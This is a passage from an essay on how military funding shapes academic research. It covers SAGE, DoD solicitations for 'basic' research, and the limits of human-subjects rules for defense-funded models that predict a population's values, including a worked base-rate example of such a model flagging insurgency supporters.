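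By the end, the Air Force had become the military's leading advocate of computers, so the scientists had influenced their sponsor at least as much as it had influenced them. But results could suffer once both sides were committed. Edwards says SAGE would probably have failed in a war, and that people fudged many of the tests to make it look as if it would work.

Most scholars need far less money than Forrester did. In a passage that the Stimson Center essay quotes, Edwards calls much grant writing "make-believe", in which scholars claimed an interest in the military's problems to pay for work they already wanted to do. Pretense of this kind would affect only their applications. But in 1952 the psychologist John Darley, whose own laboratory took Navy money, admitted that such contracts drew scholars to subjects the armed services cared about. He added that the money was so tempting that, like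 Ado Annie in the musical *Oklahoma!*, "we 'cain't say no'".

Rohde sees the same effect across a whole discipline. Between the First World War and the late 1940s, foundations supported scholars such as Quincy Wright of the University of Chicago, who studied the obstacles to world peace. During the Cold War, researchers at military-funded institutes studied how the United States could threaten force without setting off a war, and research on peace became marginal. Money was probably one reason. The Cold War was another, since nuclear weapons would have drawn many scholars to strategy whoever funded them.

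### What the calls for "basic" research ask for

US defense budgets separate basic research (category 6.1), which is done without a specific product in mind, from applied research (category 6.2). Many researchers also treat the distinction as moral, and accept money for basic research because they think it has no connection to weapons. Widder and colleagues tested this idea against the Department of Defense's calls for proposals.

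The researchers began with 46,175 solicitations from the government's public grants website. Of these, 9,292 came from the Department of Defense, and the researchers kept the 7,187 that were PDF files, issued between late 2007 and late 2023. They loaded the files into a database searchable by keyword, date and agency. To find programs that the department reissues regularly, they grouped titles by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one title into another. "Fellowship 2023" and "Fellowship 2024" differ by one character, so they would fall into the same group. The researchers also built a topic model, which sorted passages into 40 themes according to which words tend to appear together. These tools helped them choose which documents to read closely.

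The calls labelled basic research often asked for military relevance. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship invites "blue sky" research but requires it to relate to long-term national security needs. The fellowship also aims to train students for the defense workforce. An Army call suggests that research on laser sensing could help aim artillery. The Nation gives a similar example from DARPA, which put $200 million into a university program for "fundamental research" on microelectronics. The program's stated purpose was to supply technology the Defense Department would need between 2025 and 2030.

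Aims also changed within a single program. In 2016 the fellowship's neuroscience topic included devices connecting brains to machines, to help people recover from brain injuries. Later calls wanted such devices to connect soldiers to AI systems. Neither purpose was new. According to Scientific American's *Should Scientists and Engineers Resist Taking Military Money?*, DARPA officials said they wanted brain implants for injured soldiers, but one acknowledged an interest in enhancing healthy soldiers. A neuroscientist who joined such a program to treat injuries could not have limited it to that purpose.

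The department seems to have followed researchers in its choice of methods. In calls from 2017 and 2018, it criticized the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, and in several calls it forbade applicants to use it. By about 2020 the department had changed its mind, and in later calls it requested particular AI techniques soon after they became popular among academics. In one revision of a Minerva call, it changed "belief formation" to "belief propagation", the name of a well-known algorithm. This is what mutual orientation would predict, with academics supplying the methods and the military supplying the problems.

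Widder and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is limited. A solicitation shows what an agency hopes to buy, and they did not study which proposals won or what the winners did with the money. They call their readings "indicative" and do not count how many basic research calls mention military uses. They also did not compare these calls with those of civilian agencies. The National Science Foundation also asks applicants how their work will benefit society, so the military is not alone in asking for relevance, although the kind of benefit it seeks is distinctive.

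Their examples show that calling research "basic" does not separate it from military aims, but not how far the calls changed what anyone studied. The department's abrupt cancellation of social science grants in 2025 offers a better test, because researchers could now follow the scholars who lost funding. If most of them continue with the same subjects on other money, the department probably steered them less than critics believe. If they change subjects, the result will be harder to interpret, since civilian money for social science has become scarce too.

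How much a sponsor can steer research also depends on how much of a university's income it provides. Basic and applied research together made up less than 10 percent of the Defense Department's research and development spending in 2022, but some universities rely heavily on that money. Carnegie Mellon University gets 42 percent of its research funding from the department. Its computer science school distinguishes weapons research from other military work. It counted Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, as other military work because the university had not mounted any weapons on it.

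### Steering by benchmark

*To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, a 2023 paper by Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, examined how benchmarks, shared sets of problems used to score every team's system, affected language technology. According to Widder and colleagues' summary, the paper found that the Defense Department's move from "patient" funding to a culture of benchmarks meaningfully affected the field's course and culture.

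A team with long-term funding can spend years on an idea that does not work yet, but a team that has to raise its score by the next annual evaluation will find it hard to defend an approach that lowers the score at first. Benchmarks also have advantages, because they let outsiders check claims of progress and give unknown teams a chance to beat famous ones. Companies now rely on them too, so defense money cannot explain all of the field's current habits.

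In research on values, a benchmark can also determine what counts as a value or a norm. Mourning was not among the ten norms in the open evaluation of DARPA's Computational Cultural Understanding program, so a team with a better account of how people mourn would not have scored higher for it. The test could therefore discourage work on mourning without anyone ordering researchers to ignore it. If other researchers reuse the test for convenience, they will inherit the sponsor's choice of norms, perhaps without knowing that a sponsor made it.

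### Who enters a field, and who leaves

SAGE is the clearest example of military money creating a workforce. At its peak the project had about 800 programmers, by some estimates a fifth of the world's total. Many later founded companies or managed computing in private industry, so the military's influence on who became a programmer lasted after they moved to civilian work.

DARPA may now be doing something similar on a small scale in philosophy. The New Republic reports that the agency requested $5 million in 2024 for ASIMOV, a program on how well autonomous weapons could follow ethical standards, with $22 million to follow in 2025. The work would pay far more than philosophers usually earn. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns for limits on military robots, remarked that many philosophers are unemployed but wondered how many want to work for the military. Because philosophy has so few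 jobs, those who take military work could make up a large share of the people who study the ethics of autonomous weapons full time.

The defense sector is seeking to work with European scientists too. In January 2026, some 1,500 people attended the main annual meeting of Dutch physicists, where the evening usually reserved for science policy was entirely about collaboration with the Ministry of Defence. A columnist for Delta, a Dutch university newspaper, accepted that defense research is important but did not want physicists to forget climate change.

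Evidence that military funding drives people out comes mostly from personal accounts. Wendell Wallach, who writes on the ethics of technology, recalls in Fortune (2022) that he and others once saw universities as part of a reward system that selected people with "the correct values and goals" for leading positions in government and industry. His account describes what critics believed, but it can't be used to measure how many people the system turned away.

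The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers stopped taking military money and stayed in research. According to Mackenzie's *A Focus on Trust*, Kuipers was a conscientious objector during the Vietnam War and later became a Quaker. As a student at MIT, he worked out how a robot could use its sensors to map its surroundings. DARPA funded his next year of research, but he then realized that his only likely sponsors wanted the technology for cruise missiles. He decided never to take military money again, and went on to supervise 37 doctoral students at the universities of Texas and Michigan.

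Kuipers's career shows that an AI researcher could refuse military funding even when the military was one of the field's main funders. He was able to move to other AI problems that civilian agencies would fund. Someone with narrower interests might have had to leave the field, and we are less likely to hear about such cases because magazines rarely profile people who gave up research early in their careers.

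### One project and the whole body of work

Rohde borrows Edwards's distinction between two scales. A study can be sound, freely published and harmless on the small scale, yet on the large scale belong to a body of work that a military pays for because it serves military aims. Project Camelot's staff thought their study might prevent violence, but Chileans saw it as another American intervention.

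According to Rohde, the usual defense, that we should judge how people use research rather than the research itself, leaves out why the sponsor paid for it. She thinks open publication and consent forms address only small-scale problems. She accepts that values shape all research, including unsponsored research, and does not ask scholars to be pure. She worries that social science can make a political project look neutral and so protect it from criticism.

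Nobody can detect whether a sponsor is steering research by inspecting projects one at a time. A study of how to deter an enemy may be excellent, but readers can't tell from it that no one was funded to study whether the enemy felt threatened in the first place. Such gaps become visible only when someone compares everything a sponsor funded with what other sponsors funded.

But Rohde's argument gives an individual scholar little help in deciding about a particular grant. Taken strictly, it counts equally against a study of soldiers' sleep and a plan to predict revolutions, because both belong to the same body of military-funded research. The anthropologists who investigated the Human Terrain System looked at details to tell acceptable jobs from unacceptable ones under a single sponsor. Rohde's argument works better as advice to governments and universities, which decide how large the military's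 share of research funding will be. She recommends lasting civilian support for research on international affairs. Foundations provided some from the 1970s, but most of the major ones lost interest in the 1990s.

### The case for taking the money

Defenders point out that every funder has aims. *A counterbalance to impoverishment*, an opinion article in the Utrecht University publication DUB, calls it legitimate for a government to set some priorities when it pays for research. Private donors set them too. Wallach, who thought technology money already had too much influence, was writing because Yale had accepted $15.3 million from Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of Google, for a program on AI and national power. The defenders' point shows that civilian money isn't neutral, but it doesn't justify depending on one funder. If anything, it is a reason for a field to have several funders with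 different aims.

Defense-funded research has also had large civilian benefits. The Cipher Brief credits university research with contributions to GPS, lithium batteries, and night-vision goggles. In *Who Paid for Computing Technology?*, Krzyzanowski (2026) makes a similar case for computing, arguing that federal money supported many products that people credit to private companies. These benefits don't show that the military was the best sponsor. A civilian agency with the same budget might have produced as much, although Congress was not offering to fund one at that level.

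A stronger argument is that researchers on the inside can restrain a military. Les Earnest, one of the engineers who spoke with Edwards, worked on connecting SAGE to the Bomarc, an anti-aircraft missile. A colleague who reviewed the launch controls found that if an operator sent test commands to the missiles and then switched from "test" to "operate" without resetting each one, they would all rise and fire. The manufacturer quickly fixed the fault. Earnest later led the team that had to show the missile was safe enough to carry a nuclear warhead.

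An engineer who had refused to work on SAGE could not have found that fault. But Earnest also called the system "a marvelous technological solution to the wrong problem". His team could correct a switch but had no say in whether the country should spend billions on a defense against bombers that long-range missiles were about to make obsolete. Insiders can probably make a project safer more easily than they can change its purpose.

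Some writers therefore want researchers to choose among military projects. CNAS's *AI researchers should help with some military work* (2018) argued against refusing all such work. It appeared in June 2018, just after Google said it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to classify drone footage. The Dutch peace organization PAX opposes autonomous weapons, but its *Conflicted Intelligence* (2020) says working with the military is not necessarily a problem, for example on automatic landing or refuelling. It asks universities to consider how others could later use what they build.

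### The case for refusing it

Kuipers does not dispute that some military research does good. He told Trinity News, an Irish student newspaper, that his refusal to take military funding was a testimony, and that "a testimony has to be clear and visible to be useful". If he accepted harmless grants and declined the rest, people would have to study his reasons to understand his position. A complete refusal is easier to understand, but it means giving up worthwhile projects.

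A common objection is that refusing the work leaves it to less scrupulous people. This has some force when the project will go ahead anyway and a careful researcher would do it differently. It has less when suitable researchers are scarce, because a refusal may then delay or stop the project. People could also use the objection to excuse almost any job that someone else would take. And it doesn't address Kuipers's reason for refusing, which was to influence his colleagues. He never claimed that he could stop the cruise missile.

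The Pentagon can more easily replace those who refuse its work if others are willing to do it. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed AI firms and analyzed 15 interviews. None of the interviewees called the ethics of military use an absolute "deal breaker". For nearly all of them, ethics mattered less than business concerns, above all who would own the intellectual property. Several start-ups would not supply technology for lethal use, even with a human in control, but most of the interviewees would. Some worried mainly that commercial customers might object.

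Bowne serves in the US military and wanted to help the department attract more firms. Companies that don't want to work with it were probably less likely to take part, so the interviews may overstate how willing the industry is. They still suggest that the department will have suppliers even if a few companies refuse.

One interviewee from a large company compared acceptable products to cars and doubtful ones to tanks. Translation and computer vision counted as cars because the customer decides what to do with them. A model that predicts a population's opinions would also count as a car by that test, although a propaganda unit could use it as easily as a polling firm. The comparison can help a company avoid building weapons, but it does little to help the company predict how customers will use its general-purpose products.

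Refusal has more effect when people with a rare skill refuse together. When many anthropologists stayed away from the Human Terrain System, the Army staffed the program with less qualified people, as opponents of refusal would have predicted, but the program was worse as a result.

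## Do today's rules cover models of a population's values?

Today's rules only partly cover models of a population's values. Researchers who take defense money must follow US law on human subjects, the Defense Department's instruction on research, and the policies of their universities and publishers. Most of these rules protect individuals who take part in a study. But a model of a population's values may be built without any participants, and years later it may harm people who contributed nothing to its training data.

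Suppose a university laboratory wins a defense contract to model social norms in a foreign region where an insurgency is growing. The team downloads public posts by a million residents, removes the names and trains a model to predict what the community will accept. The stated purpose is to help soldiers avoid offending residents. The team publishes a paper and delivers the model to the defense department. Two years later, an intelligence unit adapts the model to identify residents who are likely to support the insurgents.

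The project is hypothetical, but its first half resembles DARPA's Computational Cultural Understanding (CCU) program and Gerard and Volkova's work with Russian posts about war.

### Who counts as a human subject

The main US law is the Common Rule, a regulation that many federal agencies share. The Defense Department's version, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), applies only if a project is research and has human subjects.

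The regulation defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. The laboratory's work fits that definition, but the intelligence unit's later use of the model probably does not. The regulation also excludes "authorized operational activities" in support of intelligence, defense and other national security missions, and each agency decides which of its own activities qualify. Some exclusion is reasonable, since an army cannot ask a review board for permission each time it gathers intelligence. But as a result, the regulation covers building the model but probably not using it against people.

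A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher either gets information by interacting with them or obtains, uses or generates "identifiable private information". Downloading a post involves no contact with its author. Information is private if people reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording them, or if they gave it for a specific purpose and expect it to stay confidential, as with a medical record. A post that anyone can read is not private in either sense. The university could therefore conclude that the project, which uses posts by a million people, has no human subjects.

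Posts from closed groups might count as private, but the team could still avoid full review. Research on existing private information is exempt if the information is publicly available, or if the researchers record it so that nobody can readily tell whose it is and do not contact or re-identify anyone. Neither exemption requires consent. Removing names is weak protection for written posts, because a search for one distinctive sentence may lead back to its author. The condition against re-identification applies to the researchers, not to an intelligence unit that later receives the model.

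People get more protection when researchers question them directly than when researchers infer their views from public posts. If interviewers asked villagers whether they sympathized with the insurgents and recorded their names, a leak could expose the villagers to prosecution, so a review board would have to check at least how the team protected their privacy. The laboratory would not need that check to infer the same sympathies from public posts.

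A civilian sponsor would not change this result. The health department's version of the Common Rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020), defines research and human subjects in the same words and has the same exclusion for national security operations. In advice published by the department, a federal advisory committee warns that exempting AI research on existing data can leave people unprotected from foreseeable harms, or unaware of how others will use what they wrote. One of its examples is research on social media posts that count as "publicly available".

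The word "generates" in the definition of a human subject might extend the rule a little further. If the laboratory ran its model on named accounts to predict their owners' politics, a board could argue that the team was generating identifiable private information. The argument might fail, because an inferred opinion is neither observed behavior nor information the person supplied. The regulation requires federal agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years and to list techniques that produce identifiable private information. The agencies could settle the question for researchers by listing models that infer political views, but intelligence units would still be outside the rule.

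### The Defense Department's own review

Defense-funded projects need a second review that projects with other funding do not. The Defense Department's Instruction 3216.02 adds requirements to the Common Rule, and Michigan State University's *MSU HRPP Manual Section 2-2-A* describes the version in force since July 2025. A federal employee called a human research protection official must review the project even if the university has found that it is exempt or has no human subjects. In June 2026 guidance, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) adds that department representatives may prohibit research that presents unacceptable hazards. The department can also suspend an award or withhold payment if researchers break the rules.

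The norm model would therefore get more official attention than the same model built by an advertising company with its own money. But the reviewer mainly checks compliance with rules on human subjects, and usually finds that few of them apply to such a project. In its solicitation for CCU, DARPA told applicants to plan as if their research would involve human subjects, and promised to look more favorably on proposals with a clear plan for review. It also said that approval and oversight by a review board was "unlikely to be required" in most cases.

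DARPA required applicants who wanted to use data from an earlier study to submit the original consent form, so that the official could confirm that it did not prohibit sharing. This check is useful when researchers want to reuse an old survey, but people who wrote public posts never signed a consent form, so the official would have nothing to compare with the new purpose.

According to Michigan State University, the instruction requires any consent form to state that the Defense Department is funding the study and that its representatives may inspect the records. The federal guidelines of 1967 did not guarantee that participants would learn who was funding the research.

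Troops asked to volunteer for research get further protection. Their superiors may not influence their decision or attend the recruitment session. If a study carries more than minimal risk and recruits troops in groups, an independent ombudsperson must be present. Military medics asked to help test an AI fitted to their own values can therefore refuse without their commander watching. Nobody recruits the residents in the example, so they have no chance to refuse.

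The department also has five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Department of Defense's *Protection of Human Subjects and Adherence to Ethical Standards* (2024), an Air Force edition of the instruction, added material on AI. In its 2026 guidance, AFRL asks whether the review board documented that it had considered the AI principles. AFRL also requires studies abroad to take account of local culture and obey local law.

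Three of the principles would help with the norm model. Equitability would require the team to look for unintended bias, such as errors that fall mainly on speakers of a minority dialect. Traceability would require it to document its data and methods. Reliability would require it to define the model's uses clearly and test the model for each one. Reliability matters most here, because a model that can detect polite refusals may be useless for identifying insurgents.

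However, the principles concern how the department builds and operates AI and do not rule out particular purposes. A well-tested system for identifying suspects, with a trained officer in charge and a way to switch it off, could satisfy all five. Also, if a university decides that a project has no human subjects, its review board may never discuss the AI principles.

### Universities, advisers and publishers

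University rules on military research often concern publication. Carnegie Mellon University, for example, normally requires that researchers be free to publish, according to Widder and colleagues. It allows restricted work in semi-autonomous units outside the academic departments, and by exception inside them. This policy would not prevent an open norm model, but most departments would need an exception from the university to build a secret one.

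Publication makes it easier to find errors and to learn what the military is paying for. It also gives the method, and perhaps the model, to anyone who wants to adapt it. The American anthropologists' 1971 ban on secret reports had the same weakness.

Some defense programs, such as DARPA's In the Moment, have ethics advisers, who can raise problems the law doesn't cover. An adviser could warn the laboratory that someone might use the norm model to find suspects. The program manager would still decide how to respond.

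Computing societies take a broader view of harm than the Common Rule. Under the Association for Computing Machinery's 2018 code, members should avoid harm and respect the privacy of groups as well as individuals. They also should not use personal information for a new purpose without the person's consent. On a strict reading, the intelligence unit's use of the posts could breach that consent guideline, and possibly the laboratory's use too. But the association can discipline only its own members, and engineers don't need to be members to work for a defense contractor.

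AI conferences have more influence, because researchers need to publish. NeurIPS, one of the largest, makes authors declare their funding. Its 2023 code of ethics opposes surveillance that endangers people or predicts protected characteristics. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues write in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) that the major conferences do not systematically assess dual-use risks. This is broadly fair, although NeurIPS sends some papers to ethics reviewers. Those reviewers see a paper about norms and a line naming the sponsor, but not the contract or the department's plans for the model. They usually see the paper after the team has finished the work.

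### Harm outside the study

Review boards weigh risks to the people in a study. Sahoo and colleagues point out that boards have no authority over harm to other people or society, or over later uses of published findings. Under the Common Rule, boards are also not supposed to count the possible long-range effects of applying new knowledge, such as effects on public policy, as research risks.

There is a good reason for this limit. A board of five or more people at one university can do little to predict how governments will use a finding ten years from now. If the board could reject studies over their possible future uses, its members might block research because they disliked the policies that research could support. Defenders of academic freedom would object to that whether the board favored or opposed the military.

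But with a norm model the later use can be easy to foresee, because the sponsor plans for reuse. In the CCU solicitation, DARPA wanted software whose parts future users could add, remove and replace. It also wanted at least "government purpose rights", which let the government use the software for its own purposes and share it with others who work for the government. Under some contracts these rights become unlimited after five years unless the two sides agree otherwise. The researchers keep ownership and may sell their work commercially. These terms are ordinary and help taxpayers avoid paying twice for the same software. They also mean the laboratory in the example would have no say when the intelligence unit adapted its model.

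The harm can also fall on a group. If the model learns that members of one religious minority are more likely to criticize the government, an officer could treat the whole minority with suspicion, including people who never go online. Those people could not complain to a review board about misuse of their data, because researchers never had any data about them.

### Looking for insurgents in a million people

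Even with an accurate model, the intelligence unit's plan would mostly flag people who don't support the insurgency. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the region's million residents are supporters, and that the model catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It would flag 900 supporters and about 50,000 other people. These figures are invented, and the accuracy rates are generous, since Gerard and Volkova's method did much worse at the easier task of picking the more popular of two replies.

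| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| Total | 50,850 | 949,150 | 1,000,000 |

The unit gets a list of 50,850 people, of whom only 900, or 1.8 percent, support the insurgency. The model still classifies 949,950 of the million residents correctly, so a contractor could truthfully advertise it as 95 percent accurate, although a model that flagged nobody would be 99.9 percent accurate.

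The general formula for the share of flagged people who are supporters is

*q* = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is the share of residents who support the insurgency, *c* is the share of supporters the model correctly flags, and *f* is the share of other residents it wrongly flags. When *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first because almost all residents are not supporters. For half of the list to be correct, *f* would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.09 percent. If 1 in 20 residents supported the insurgency instead of 1 in 1,000, about 49 percent of the same model's list would be correct.

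The list could still be useful as a first step, since a person on it is about 18 times as likely to be a supporter as a resident chosen at random. The unit could then run a second check on the 50,850 people listed. If that check were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would leave about 3,308 people, of whom 810 would be supporters. About three quarters of the people on the shorter list would still not be supporters. In practice the second check would probably do worse, because both models may well misclassify the same sarcastic post.

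The harm depends on how the unit uses the list. If analysts only read more public posts, most people on the list will never notice. If soldiers search houses or make arrests, most of the people they target will have had nothing to do with the insurgency, and this may win it new supporters.

The average can also hide an unfair distribution of errors. Suppose that 100,000 of the residents belong to a minority whose dialect the model handles badly, and that it wrongly flags 20 percent of them. Its overall error rate could still be 5 percent if it wrongly flagged only about 3.3 percent of everyone else. Members of the minority would then be six times as likely as other residents to be wrongly flagged.

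No research rule would require anyone to do this arithmetic before using the model. The department's reliability principle comes closest, because it calls for testing within a defined use. A useful test would measure how many people the model wrongly flags in a population where supporters are rare. A test on equal numbers of supporters and others would make the model look far better, since about 95 percent of the people it flagged would be supporters.

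### What could fill the gap

Naming the sponsor is the easiest remedy. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that conferences add a form on which authors list foreseeable military uses, the uses they object to, and any conditions they recommend. The form would take about an hour to fill in, and other researchers could use it to learn where a model came from before building on it. But the residents whose posts trained the model are unlikely to read a conference paper, and authors can disclose a sponsor accurately without changing anything about the project. Sahoo and colleagues also warn that documenting a risk can become a substitute for acting on it.

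A dual-use review before release would go further. Reviewers could ask the laboratory to test whether its norm model can identify political dissidents, and to withhold the trained model if it can. The review would delay publication and require reviewers who understand both the technology and the region. Withholding the model would keep it from outsiders but not from the sponsor, who already has a copy. For defense contracts, a university would do better to hold the review before signing, when it can still negotiate the terms or refuse the money.

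Limits on reuse address the later harm more directly. Sahoo and colleagues propose licenses that forbid certain uses, such as mass surveillance of political opponents, and let the university audit whoever holds the technology. The university might lose licensing income and would have to pay for the audits. A defense contract poses a more basic obstacle, because a license for outside users would not remove rights the government had already acquired. The university would have to write the limit into the contract, and DARPA wanted fewer restrictions. Even if the Defense Department agreed, a university could hardly audit a classified operation.

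The most ambitious proposal is an institutional veto, which would let a committee stop the transfer or use of research if it found a credible risk of weaponization, surveillance abuse or a breach of international law. In one example from Sahoo and colleagues, the committee includes at least two faculty members, one expert on ethics or policy, and two people from communities that the research might affect. Researchers could appeal, and the institution could not punish anyone for objecting.

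Sahoo and colleagues want the veto to apply to the transfer and use of technology, not to inquiry or publication. But their sample grant condition also requires the committee to review certain research before publication. Universities would first have to decide whether to allow such reviews, since many scholars who would accept a check on contracts would resist one on papers.

The proposal rests on comparisons with nuclear inspections, export controls and review boards for medical research. These show that institutions can refuse dangerous work, but a trained model, unlike uranium, is easy to copy. Sahoo and colleagues also offer a mathematical model in which responsibility weakens as it passes between more people. With their default figures and six actors, only 13 percent of it remains enforceable. They assume that a veto would keep all of it enforceable, so the model illustrates their argument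 but is not evidence that a veto would work.

A committee that feared manipulation might also veto useful research, such as a study of how to resist foreign propaganda, because the same findings would help a propagandist. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that hostile interests could capture a committee. Choosing the committee's community members would also be hard in a region at war, where the government, the insurgents and the minority would each claim to speak for the residents.

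A university veto would also not cover much of the work, because researchers can move to private institutes, as SORO's staff did, and companies such as Aptima do not need a university's permission. Conditions set by a funder would also apply to companies, but here the funder is also the customer.

The Defense Department could close part of the gap without a new law. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a department head may apply some or all of the Common Rule to projects it does not otherwise cover. The Secretary could use this power for any defense-funded model trained to predict a population's political or moral views, and require another test and review before anyone adapted the model to a new purpose. In the example, the intelligence unit would have to report that 98 percent of its list was wrong before it could act on it.

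This would slow urgent operations, and the reviewers would still work for the organization that wanted to use the model. The Secretary could also withdraw the order as easily as issue it. Congress could make the requirement harder to withdraw by writing it into law and having the results reported to a committee that can see classified work.
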